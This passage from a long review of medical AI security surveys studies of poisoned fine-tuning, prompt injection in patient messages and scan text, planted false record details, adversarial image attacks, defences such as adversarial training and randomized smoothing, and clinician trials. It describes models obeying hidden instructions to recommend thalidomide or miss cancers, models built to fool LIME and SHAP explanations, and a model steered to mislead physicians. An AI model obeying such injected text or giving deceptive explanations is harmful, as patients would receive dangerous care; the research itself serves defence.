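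Yang and colleagues' figures are slightly less discouraging. On one benchmark, the GPT-4o model with poisoned vaccine advice scored 69.9%, compared with 73.6% for the clean model. The standard errors were about 0.7 points each, so chance does not easily explain the gap. But a hospital with only the poisoned model could not make this comparison, and a score of about 70% would give it no reason to worry. The poisoned and clean models that gave advice on tests scored about the same.

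The poisoned models also had larger values in the weights that fine-tuning had added, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this could help detect an attack. Shrinking those values in the Llama 3.3 model reduced unnecessary X-ray recommendations from 100% to 72%, but it helped less with some other tasks. To detect an attack this way, an inspector would again need to know what a clean model's weights look like.

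Alber and colleagues instead check the model's output. Their program compares it with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts, such as which drugs treat which diseases. The program caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that percentage with the percentage of its alarms that were correct, was 85.7%. This implies that about 80% of its alarms were correct.

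In routine use, the share of alarms that are correct could be much lower than 80%, for the same reason that most positive results from the screening model were false. If half the passages in the test were harmful, the check flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At the same error rates, if only 100 of every 10,000 passages were harmful in practice, the check would catch 92 and raise more than 2,200 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

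Unlike benchmarks, the method examines the answer a patient would receive, so it should work whether the falsehood entered through the training data, the weights or the prompt. It seems less suited to catching advice that is harmful but not false. An answer that omits a vaccine or includes an unnecessary MRI scan may not contradict any relationship in the database.

### Hidden instructions in a patient's message

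Prompt injection places instructions in a model's input without changing the model or its training data. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Each of the 12 scenarios ran three times per model with hidden instructions and three times without, producing 108 injected dialogues and 108 controls.

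Each dialogue had six turns. In the third, when the patient asked for treatment, the researchers' software added the hidden instructions to the message. Some instructions used details of the patient's condition to promote red ginseng or an opioid. Others cited invented research or guidelines to support more dangerous treatments, such as thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman with nausea.

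At the fourth turn, the models gave unsafe advice in 102 of the 108 injected dialogues (94.4%) and in 4 of the controls (3.7%). The patient then asked about safety, which gave the model a chance to correct itself. At the sixth turn, the models still gave the harmful recommendation in 75 of the 108 injected dialogues (69.4%). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave unsafe advice in every injected dialogue at the fourth turn, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36. At the sixth turn, Haiku still gave the harmful recommendation in 14 dialogues, compared with 30 for GPT-4o-mini and 31 for Gemini.

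The difference between 94.4% and 3.7% is far too large to be due to chance. The 108 dialogues are repetitions of 36 combinations of scenario and model, so the exact rate is less certain than it would be with 108 independent dialogues. The paper also breaks its results down by how harmful the advice was, but those counts do not match its list of scenarios, so the overall figures are more reliable.

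In October 2025, Lee and colleagues ran a smaller test on three flagship models, using only the thalidomide scenario and a refined attack that began with the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four. None of the models recommended it in the control runs. The results show that the flagship models had no dependable protection against this attack, but five runs are too few to establish a failure rate of 100%. A model that failed 55% of the time would still fail every run in about one in 20 sets of five runs.

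### What the attacker would have to control

The attack in the follow-up experiment relies on malicious code in the patient's browser that rewrites her messages before they reach the model. The same code could also change the answer on her screen to recommend thalidomide, whatever the model had written. Protecting her from this particular threat requires a secure browser, because a more robust model would not help.

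The results matter more where the attacker controls only something the model reads. Lee and colleagues mention web searches, retrieved documents and health records as possible routes but did not test them, and the success rate could be different. In their experiments, the hidden instructions were in the user's message, and developers train models to do what users ask. A model might be less likely to follow an instruction it finds in a referral letter.

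In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that add words to a medical image. Hospitals often receive scans from outside practices, sometimes on a disc, so an attacker would not need to control the hospital's screens. The images came from 18 patients with confirmed cancers and included CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, tissue slides, endoscopy images and photographs of melanomas. The researchers asked four models to describe each image and made 594 attacks that instructed the models to report that the organ looked healthy.

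| Share of cancers missed | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Reka Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden instruction | 35% | 17% | 22% | 41% |
| Hidden instruction | 70% | 57% | 89% | 92% |

The models missed many cancers before any attack, so nobody should have relied on them for diagnosis. The instruction still made all four considerably worse. Unlike the pixel attacks, it required no surrogate model or calculation, because it was written in ordinary words.

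The researchers placed the instruction in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in the previous image, where it was less effective. They also tried tiny or faint lettering that a person would probably overlook. On GPT-4o and Reka Core, this worked about as well as large, clear lettering. The two Claude models missed fewer cancers when the lettering was faint than when it was clear (14% instead of 69% for one model, and 33% instead of 58% for the other), perhaps because they often failed to read it.

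In Yang and colleagues' experiments, PMC-Llama, a medical model, recommended dangerous drug combinations for only 11% of patients after a malicious prompt, while most of the other models did so for more than 60%. The researchers attribute this to PMC-Llama's poor ability to follow instructions of any kind. Poisoned fine-tuning, which doesn't depend on that ability, raised its figure to 74%. Making a model better at following a doctor's instructions may therefore also make it better at following an attacker's.

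### False details without any instruction

A sentence in a patient's notes can mislead a model without containing an instruction. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease that does not exist. After physicians checked the cases, the researchers gave them to six models and counted how often a model elaborated on the invented detail, for example by explaining the result of a fictitious test.

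The models made this error in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and setting. They made it slightly more often on shorter cases than on longer ones with the same medical content. Setting the models to give their most probable answer, with no random variation, made no significant difference, so chance in the choice of words does not alone explain the errors.

Omar also led a larger study of false claims in real documents, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in 2026. According to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), the researchers inserted one invented recommendation into each of several real hospital discharge summaries, such as advising a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. They also used simulated cases and health claims from social media. Accounts of the study's size differ. The University of Nebraska Medical Center gives 20 models and 3.4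 million prompts, but Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the researchers' institution, gives nine models and more than a million prompts.

The models often repeated the false claims. The researchers presented some of the claims with a faulty argument attached, such as an appeal to popularity or authority. Most of these arguments made the models less likely to accept the claim, but an appeal to authority made them more likely to accept it, according to *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a news summary of the study. Hospital notes have that kind of authority by default, because they are written in professional language and a clinician has usually signed them.

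### Warning the model in the prompt

The easiest response to both problems is to add a warning to the model's instructions. Omar and colleagues tested a prompt designed to discourage the models from building on false details. It lowered the average error rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o performed best, and its rate fell from 53% to 23%.

Clusmann and colleagues tried a prompt that told the models to answer ethically, a second copy of the model that checked the first copy's answer for malicious content, and both together. None of these helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical prompt reduced successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%.

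A warning about false details helped GPT-4o, but a warning against hidden instructions did not. The two studies used different prompts and tasks, so the comparison is loose. The difference may arise because a hidden instruction can directly contradict the warning, whereas a false detail does not. Even in the best result, the model failed in about one case in four, which is too often for a hospital to treat the warning as its main protection.

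### Why accidental and planted falsehoods work alike

Suppose a doctor types "no known allergies" by mistake into the record of a patient who is allergic to penicillin, and someone else makes the same entry in another allergic patient's record to harm her. If the records are otherwise identical, the model receives the same input and is equally likely to recommend penicillin. It cannot take the writer's intention into account because the intention is not in the text.

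The model could sometimes recognise the content as false, but it gets little training in doing so. Most statements in clinical notes are true, and a model that flagged all of them as doubtful would be useless for summarising a record. Eyal Klang, a senior author of the 2026 study, told HealthExec (*Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*) that current systems can treat confident medical language as true by default. In his view, how a claim is written affects their responses more than whether it is true.

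Models also give in to honest mistakes that users make in conversation. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me!*, tested 17 models on medical multiple-choice questions. They let the model choose the correct answer, then suggested the wrong ones one at a time, as a worried patient might. On questions based on the US licensing examination, accuracy at the end of the conversation was on average 16.4 percentage points lower than when the models saw all the options together. When the correct response was to reject every option, accuracy was on average 32.4 points lower.

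The researchers also tested how models that had correctly rejected a wrong answer responded to another suggestion. Models often switched to the new suggestion at nearly the same rate whether it was right or wrong, so they were responding to the suggestion itself and not to its merits. An attacker could exploit this tendency, and a patient who has read about the wrong disease online can also trigger it.

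A hospital can use ordinary mistakes to learn something about its exposure to attacks. It could insert harmless errors into copies of old records and count how many appear in the model's summaries. Measures that catch accidental errors, such as confirming an allergy with the patient before prescribing, also catch planted ones.

Accidental errors and deliberate edits pose different risks to patients, however. If 1% of records contain a serious accidental error and the model passes on 66% of these errors, about 0.7% of patients are affected. An attacker who edits a particular woman's record has a 66% chance of affecting her. If he can see the output and reword the entry, and each attempt is independent, his chance rises to 96% after three attempts. He can also choose the error that would harm her most.

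### How far the results apply to newer models

None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. The most recent model tested was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which Guo and colleagues used in January 2026 to study honest suggestions rather than attacks. The delay between testing and publication is often long. For example, *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports on models queried in February and March 2025.

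A newer or larger model is not necessarily safer. In Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, Llama 3.3 was easier to corrupt than the older Llama 2 models, and GPT-4o was no more robust than GPT-4. In the 2026 study of false claims, larger models tended to resist the claims better, but there were exceptions. Lee and colleagues' two experiments don't show whether flagship models are safer than small ones, because the flagship models faced a stronger attack.

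GPT-5.2 shows that a model can improve in one respect and remain weak in another. On difficult cases from medical journals, its accuracy fell by only 2.3 points when it was given wrong answers one at a time, compared with 16.8 points for GPT-4o. When every suggestion was wrong and it should have rejected them all, its success rate fell by 29.5 points. Testing only whether it could defend a correct diagnosis would have missed this weakness. A hospital that wants to know how a newer model handles false records or hidden instructions has to test the version it plans to use on both.

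## Experiments on defences, confidence scores and explanations

Warning prompts gave language models only inconsistent protection. For models that read images, researchers have tested defences that change how developers train the model or how the software runs it. Most of these tests measure whether the answer stays correct. But clinicians also judge a result by its stated confidence, the other diagnoses listed with it, or a highlighted region of the scan, and an attacker can change those too.

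### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the model practises on altered cases that keep their correct labels. The training algorithm repeats these steps many thousands of times:

1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. For each pixel, calculate which direction of change would increase the model's error, and move the pixel a little that way.
3. If a pixel has moved further than the permitted limit, bring it back to the limit. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically about ten times.
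4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce its error on the altered images.

Dong and colleagues define the goal as finding the parameters that minimise adversarial risk. Steps 2 and 3 look for the maximum in the formula for that risk, and step 4 reduces the average.

The worst permitted change moves the log-odds of the 100-input risk score by 1.0, which is 0.1 times the sum of its weights. It would move the log-odds of a score with five inputs, each weighted 0.4, by only 0.2. Training against the worst change therefore favours a few strong signals over many faint ones.

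Adversarial training does not guarantee that a model will resist attack, because the search in steps 2 and 3 can miss the worst change and the model is trained only on changes of one kind and size. It is also slow. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, estimate that training with a ten-step search takes roughly ten times as long as ordinary training.

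### Tissue slides and two kinds of network

Convolutional networks, long the standard for medical images, pass small filters over an image to detect local patterns. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and compare each patch with the others. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained both kinds of model to tell three types of kidney cancer apart on slides from 897 patients. They tested the models on slides from 249 patients at another hospital, giving the attacker full access to each model.

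| AUC for kidney cancer type | No attack | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Convolutional, adversarially trained | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Transformer, adversarially trained | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

Even the strong attack changed each pixel by at most 0.0015. A doctor shown altered images began to notice noise when the maximum change was about 0.13 for one model and 0.19 for the other. On the harder task of telling two types of stomach cancer apart, the strong attack lowered the convolutional network's AUC from 0.782 to 0. Adversarial training raised its AUC under attack to 0.595 but lowered its AUC on unaltered slides to 0.754.

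Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommended transformers for pathology because they resisted attack without special training. The table supports this for ordinary training, but after adversarial training the convolutional network did slightly better than the transformer at every attack strength. The transformers' advantage also nearly disappeared when the limit rose to 0.1. At that limit, five attacks succeeded against the ordinarily trained transformer 55% to 61% of the time.

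The study also shows that the protection from adversarial training can be narrow. The training used added noise, whereas the AdvDrop attack removes fine detail from an image. At AdvDrop's highest setting, adversarial training raised the attack's success rate from 56% to 76% against the convolutional network and from 45% to 64% against the transformer.

Most large pathology models now use transformers. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* points out that attackers can exploit the way these models link distant patches, so the 2022 result is weak evidence that the newer models are safe.

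### What adversarial training costs in accuracy

Mouton and colleagues measured how much accuracy medical models lose in the theoretical trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They used five public collections of small medical images and allowed attacks to change each pixel by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on untouched images by 2 to 12 percentage points. Under a strong combination of attacks, the ordinary models got almost every image wrong, while the adversarially trained ones were still 57% to 74% accurate.

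These are the results for the two collections with the largest losses. The last column is the average over artificial corruptions such as blur, noise and contrast changes.

| Average accuracy across classes | Untouched | Under attack | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, ordinary training | 88.6% | about 0% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides, adversarial training | 76.1% | 57.5% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary training | 82.9% | about 0% | 27.7% |
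| Retinal scans, adversarial training | 72.6% | 59.0% | 60.9% |

If 1,000 patients were spread evenly across the tissue classes, the adversarially trained model would misclassify about 125 more of them than the ordinary model, even without an attack. The images measured only 32 by 32 pixels, so the loss of accuracy could differ at clinical resolution.

Mouton and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which a model learns only from slightly altered images with swapped labels. The new model scored 59% on unaltered tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing. Medical images therefore contain the same kind of useful but fragile patterns as everyday photographs.

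The loss of accuracy from adversarial training varies between datasets. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial training did not reduce accuracy on unaltered chest X-rays but did reduce it on lung ultrasound. The size of the training set may matter. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021) found clear losses with small sets of knee MRI and lung CT scans and a smaller loss with 191,027 chest X-rays.

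Han and colleagues then almost closed the gap with dual batch normalization, a technique that uses one set of values to rescale a network's internal signals for untouched images and another for altered ones. The adversarially trained models then did about as well as ordinary ones on all three kinds of scan, except at detecting pneumonia, perhaps because only 2.4% of the X-rays showed it. The technique is difficult to use in practice because the software must choose a set of scaling values for each new scan with no indication of whether an attacker has altered it. On kidney slides, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that it gave no more protection than ordinary adversarial training.

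### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which combines a model's answers to many noisy copies of a scan, does come with a proof. In the standard version, the software returns the most common answer. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that this answer cannot change if an attacker moves the scan by less than

certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

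where σ is the size of the noise in each pixel and p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer. The radius is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to the nearest error is the same, with the error rate equal to 1 − p. For an ordinary model it is an estimate, but for the smoothed model it is a guaranteed minimum, whatever network the software runs and whatever method the attacker uses.

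If the noise is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and 99% of copies get the same answer, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. On a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, that covers a change of 0.26% to every pixel. The attacks by Bortsova and colleagues changed each pixel by up to 1%, which can put an image 2.24 away from the original. To cover that with the same agreement, the noise would have to be about 0.96, almost the full brightness range, and few lesions would remain visible. A patch that changes 1,000 pixels by half the range is at a distance of about 16, far outside any useful radius.

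The software also has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. If all of 100 copies agree, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is only 93.3%, which reduces the radius in this example to 0.38. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) calculate in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* that running 100 copies would also raise their malaria model's time per image from about 0.1 seconds to 10 seconds.

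The radius, like the voting certificates for poisoned training data, guarantees a stable answer, which may still be wrong. Cohen and colleagues therefore counted only answers that were both correct and certified. On ImageNet, 49% of images met that standard at a radius of 0.5.

### A defence that failed a stronger test

Hasan and colleagues studied models that detect malaria parasites in images of blood cells, for use on phones and portable microscopes. To fit a transformer onto a small device, they quantized it, storing its numbers as 8-bit integers. This shrank the model from 110 to 28 megabytes and left its accuracy at about 98%. They also expected quantization to work as a defence, because attack methods follow the slope of the model's error and rounding turns a smooth slope into flat steps.

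Compression helped against a weak attack but not against a stronger one. An attack that calculated the direction of change once and took a single step left the compressed model with 68% accuracy and the uncompressed one with 15%. A 20-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 3% of the brightness range reduced the compressed model's accuracy to 0%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so an accuracy of 0% means the attacker could reverse the diagnosis of every cell.

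Hasan and colleagues attribute the early success to gradient masking, in which a defence hides the slope from simple attacks but does not remove the errors. Their listed procedure suggests that masking is not the full explanation, because it calculates the altered images on the uncompressed model, where the slope is smooth, and then runs both models on them. Whatever the reason for the 68%, this procedure also means that an attacker with the original model can ignore the rounding. An attacker who had only a small convolutional network as a surrogate did much worse, and the compressed transformer kept 81% accuracy even with a limit of 10%.

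The failure follows a known pattern. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven relied on hiding the slope, and attacks designed around each defence broke six of those completely and one partly. A test is convincing only if the attacker knows the defence and adapts to it. The evidence for *DFU-GCNet*, a model that classifies diabetic foot ulcers, is thin by that standard, because the model kept 96% accuracy under a single-step attack, the same kind of test that made the malaria model look safe.

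### Detecting or cleaning altered images

A hospital could run images through another program before they reach the model, instead of making the model itself more robust. Dong and colleagues describe detectors, which classify each image as untouched or altered, and clean-up programs, which are meant to remove any alteration before diagnosis. They warn that clean-up is riskier for medical images than for photographs, because the evidence of disease may occupy only a few pixels and the program could erase it.

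In 2021, Ma, Niu and colleagues reported in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* that simple detectors could detect adversarial images with an AUC above 0.98, because the altered images produced unusual signals inside the diagnostic model. Yao, He and colleagues responded the same year in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* with an attack also designed to keep those signals within the normal range. The new images still changed the diagnosis and evaded several leading detectors on retinal photographs and chest X-rays.

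A detector can still stop attackers who don't know about it, but if altered scans are rare, nearly all of its alarms will be false.

### Whether resistance to attack helps at a new hospital

If fragile patterns cause errors both under attack and on unfamiliar scanners, a model that ignores them should do better in both situations. Mouton and colleagues' results on corrupted images support this. The adversarially trained model beat the ordinary one on four of their five image collections, by as much as 33 percentage points. The exception was chest X-rays of pneumonia. However, all the corruptions were computer-generated, and they didn't test images from new hospitals.

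Han and colleagues tested their models on 22,433 chest X-rays from another collection. Their repaired model had been as good as the ordinary one on X-rays from the original collection. On the new X-rays it came close, but was slightly worse at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and collapsed lung tissue. The model given adversarial training without the repair did worse still. Resistance to attack did not make the models more accurate on the new X-rays.

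The kind of shift matters. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues raised the contrast of X-rays and mammograms, and both raised and lowered it for ultrasound, where pressing too hard on the probe can reduce contrast. On X-rays and ultrasound, ordinary and adversarially trained models were both sensitive to the change, which made their stated probabilities less accurate. Models trained on images with altered contrast were less affected but easier to attack. A method that combined both kinds of training was usually best or second best on each measure, though it slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered ultrasound images.

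Good performance on unfamiliar images does not reliably indicate resistance to attack either. *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?* (2024) tested ways of training cancer classifiers to work across hospitals. It reports that its own method also made models much more resistant to attack, but the method with the second-best results across hospitals left them far more vulnerable. The malaria transformer classified 98.2% of cells correctly under the heaviest blur in its study, but none under the 20-step attack.

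*The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve large pathology models in two ways. The first test searched for the most damaging change of a given size, such as noise, a different stain or a rotation. The second grouped similar images and tested each model on a group that its final classifying layer had not seen in training. Virchow2 and UNI2 did well on both tests. H-Optimus-0 and H-Optimus-1, which have over a billion parameters, did well on unfamiliar groups but withstood damaging changes no better than mid-sized models.

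EXAONEPath and Phikon-v2 were among the best models at resisting damaging changes. But *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that a simple classifier could identify which hospital an image came from using the models' internal descriptions of it, with 98.7% accuracy for EXAONEPath and 99.3% for Phikon-v2. A model that records the hospital so clearly may use it as a shortcut to the diagnosis. In another test, Virchow2 was the only model whose descriptions identified the type of cancer better than the hospital.

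The two kinds of robustness therefore overlap, but testing one does not replace testing the other. A hospital needs test results both from sites outside the training data and against an attacker who knows the defence.

### Confidence that changes while the answer stays the same

Suppose the screening hospital sends a scan to a radiologist whenever the model's stated confidence is below 80%. If the model classifies a sick patient as healthy with 60% confidence, a radiologist would review her scan. An attacker who raises the stated confidence to 95% prevents that review without changing the model's answer. The small pixel changes in the 2018 experiments had a similar side effect, making the models completely confident in their wrong answers.

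*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that lowers a model's confidence when it is right and raises it when it is wrong, without changing any of its answers. On ImageNet, very small changes to the images were enough to make models more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Averaging several separately trained models, a common way to get more reliable confidence scores, did not prevent this. The attacker must know which answers are wrong, which is realistic for someone who targets one patient and knows her diagnosis.

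Accuracy stays the same under this attack, so a hospital that monitors only accuracy would not notice it. Checking calibration could reveal a large-scale attack, but a single altered scan would barely affect the result. In *Calibration Attacks* (2024), Obadinma, Zhu and Guo tested many existing defences and methods of correcting confidence scores, as well as new ones, including adversarial training on images altered to shift confidence. All had significant limitations. The safest fix may be a change in procedure, such as having a radiologist also read a random sample of the scans that the model marks negative with high confidence.

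### Prediction sets that leave out the true diagnosis

Some systems list every diagnosis that remains plausible. Conformal prediction, a method for producing such lists, guarantees that they will contain the true diagnosis for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. The developers take past cases with known diagnoses and record the probability that the model gave to the correct one. If it was at least 15% in nine out of ten cases, the system lists every diagnosis with a probability of 15% or more. The guarantee requires almost no assumptions about the model, but new patients and past cases must resemble random draws from the same population.

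An attacker breaks that condition. Suppose a model gives a skin photograph a 70% probability of being a harmless mole and 30% of being melanoma, so the system lists both. After the attacker slightly alters the photograph, the probabilities might be 95% and 5%. "Mole" is still the leading answer, but melanoma is no longer listed. The doctor sees a single diagnosis and reasonably takes it as a sign of certainty.

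In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (2022), Gendler, Weng and colleagues showed that attacks can push coverage below the promised level, and proposed a fix based on randomized smoothing. The system averages each diagnosis's score over noisy copies of the image, which limits how far an attacker can shift the score. It then lowers the threshold to allow for the largest possible shift. With noise of 0.25 and an attacker who can change the image by half that amount, a threshold of 15% would drop to about 6%.

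A lower threshold gives longer lists. In 2024, Yan, Romano and Weng found in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that the 2022 guarantee did not hold in practice, because software can average only a limited number of noisy copies and the proof had ignored the resulting error. Once they corrected for this, the original method often listed every possible label, which always includes the correct one but gives a doctor no useful information. Their improved versions gave much shorter lists, but like Gendler and colleagues, they tested them on everyday photographs.

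### Explanations that look innocent

A saliency map colours the parts of a scan that most affect the model's answer. Han and colleagues asked six radiologists to rate 100 maps for each kind of scan, from 0 for useless to 5 for clearly pointing to the disease. Maps from ordinary models averaged about 0.5. Maps from the repaired adversarially trained models scored much higher, averaging 2.7 for X-rays, 2.5 for CT and 2.2 for MRI, though these scores are still near the middle of the scale. The radiologists saw only maps of untouched scans, so their ratings don't show whether a map would survive manipulation.

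Ordinary saliency maps can often be manipulated. In *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues altered photographs so that the saliency map took almost any shape they chose, while the photographs looked the same and the models' outputs hardly changed. On a scan, the same method could move the highlight from a scanner label to the lung, which would reassure a doctor checking that the model had used the right part of the image. They traced the problem to sharp bends in how the output depends on the input, and found that smoothing these bends made the maps harder to manipulate.

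A supplier can also build a model whose explanations mislead. LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods, change a record in many ways and measure how the model's output changes. Many of the altered records do not resemble any real person's, for example because they combine a child's age with an old man's diagnoses. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, published in 2020, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that detect such artificial records. The models based their predictions for real people only on race or sex but used a harmless feature for artificial records, so the explanations named the harmless feature instead.

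The experiments used data about reoffending, local crime rates and credit, not medical records. The deception worked more completely against LIME than against SHAP, which tends to divide the attribution for a prediction among several features. A medical model built this way might lower the priority of patients with a certain insurer while its explanations listed only blood pressure and age.

Carmichael and Scheirer proposed a defence in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023). Their program compares a model's predictions for artificial records with its predictions for similar real ones. If the predictions differ suspiciously, the program warns the user and removes the artificial records responsible before producing an explanation. A hospital could also test the model on real patients' records, changing only the insurer and counting how many predictions change. The model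 could not easily distinguish these test records from ordinary ones, because every other entry is genuine.

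## Experiments and surveys on how clinicians and patients respond

Hospitals rarely let a model treat patients without a doctor first seeing its answer and deciding what to do. If doctors could usually recognise a manipulated answer, an attacker would gain little by producing one, and hospitals could worry less about model security. Several research groups have tested how well doctors do this by giving them altered scans, deliberately harmful advice, or advice with planted mistakes.

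### Physicians advised by a misleading model

Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*. They recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines, all with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain injury or illness. The physicians made a series of diagnostic or treatment decisions on anonymised cases with the help of a conversational model.

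Each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions, without knowing it. Under one set, the model was supposed to steer the physician towards the correct option, and under the other, towards a harmful one. Experts had agreed on which options were correct and which were harmful. The physicians made 2,485 such decisions, about 11 each.

| Share of decisions | Model told to help | Model told to harm |
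|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2% | 49% |
| Correct | 83% | 25% |
| Neither | 15% | 26% |

When the model had the harmful instructions, 190 of the 225 physicians made at least one harmful decision, compared with 21 when the model was helping. After statistical adjustment, the difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 43 to 51). More experienced physicians were not clearly less likely to make harmful decisions.

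Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision, 141 reported nothing unusual about the model. Only two physicians in the study reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation. At that rate, if 20 physicians in one department used such a model for a similar number of decisions, the chance that any of them would suspect this is only about one in six. A hospital therefore can't count on staff complaints to reveal such an attack.

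The physician Brian Hudes notes in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* that the experiment's preprint has not been peer reviewed and that the physicians worked from written cases. In an intensive care unit, a nurse might notice the model's error in time, or the patient's deterioration might reveal it. The cases also came from a single field of medicine. The experiment compared a helpful model with a harmful one, so part of the fall in correct decisions, from 83% to 25%, may reflect the loss of good advice. That comparison doesn't show how the physicians would have decided alone.

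The attacker in this threat model controls the model's instructions, perhaps from inside the supplier or through prompt injection, and can make the model generate arguments for the harmful option over several exchanges. Altering a scan to fool a screening model produces a false negative but no argument for it, so the 49% figure should not be applied to that case.

For conversational models, though, the result is strong evidence against relying on the doctor as a safeguard. Physicians accepted the harmful option about half the time, and in other experiments hidden instructions made language models give unsafe advice in most simulated conversations. Review by a doctor would reduce the harm to patients from such an attack, but a great deal would remain.

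### Mammograms with cancer added or removed

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) studied attacks that inserted cancerous tissue into mammograms of healthy women and removed it from mammograms of women with cancer. They altered the images using generative adversarial networks, in which one network alters images while another tries to tell the altered images from real ones, so that the alterations become steadily more convincing.

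The researchers targeted a breast cancer model they had built using images from 1,284 women. The model was mediocre even before the attack, recognising only 44 of the 74 cancer images in the test set. After the researchers removed the cancerous tissue from those 44, it classified 42 of them as negative. It had also classified 319 cancer-free images correctly, but it called 209 of them positive after the researchers inserted cancerous tissue. The alterations reversed 251 of the model's 363 correct answers, or 69.1%.

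When Zhou and colleagues scored the model on what the altered images appeared to show, its AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.82 on the real images. In that sense it classified the altered images well, but the images were false. As with a falsified blood result, making the model more robust would not help much, and a radiologist who looks at the altered images sees the same false evidence.

To test whether radiologists could recognize altered images, the researchers recruited five breast imaging specialists with from less than one year to 14 years of experience. The radiologists viewed one image at a time and labeled it real, not real or uncertain, without having to make a diagnosis. They identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images.

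The readers also doubted many genuine mammograms. Before seeing any altered images, they looked at 100 real ones without being told that all were real. The two best readers recognised 89% and 92% of them as genuine, but one recognised only 60%. Readers generally did better on real images once altered ones were mixed in, and the reader who had scored 60% rose to 94%. Even at 94%, a radiologist would doubt 600 of every 10,000 genuine mammograms.

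Training did not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues showed the radiologists 100 real images beside their altered versions and a third image marking the differences, but gave no further guidance. Afterwards, the two most experienced radiologists were significantly worse at recognising genuine mammograms, and the other three showed no significant change. Zhou and colleagues think the comparison may have confused the radiologists. A taught course might work better.

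Radiologists might do better or worse in a clinic than in the experiment. They could compare a scan with the patient's earlier images and notes, which the experiment did not provide, and they would see it at full resolution. But the radiologists in the experiment were looking for fakes, which nobody asks them to do in routine work. In an earlier experiment, *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues added lung nodules to CT scans or removed them. Three unwarned radiologists accepted nearly all of the false findings, and they still misread most of the altered scans after a warning.

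### Why a radiologist can catch some attacks

A radiologist has a much better chance of catching the attacks used in most experiments, which make only small pixel changes. These changes leave the tumour visible, so the model's answer conflicts with the image. Zhou and colleagues expect experts to notice this conflict easily.

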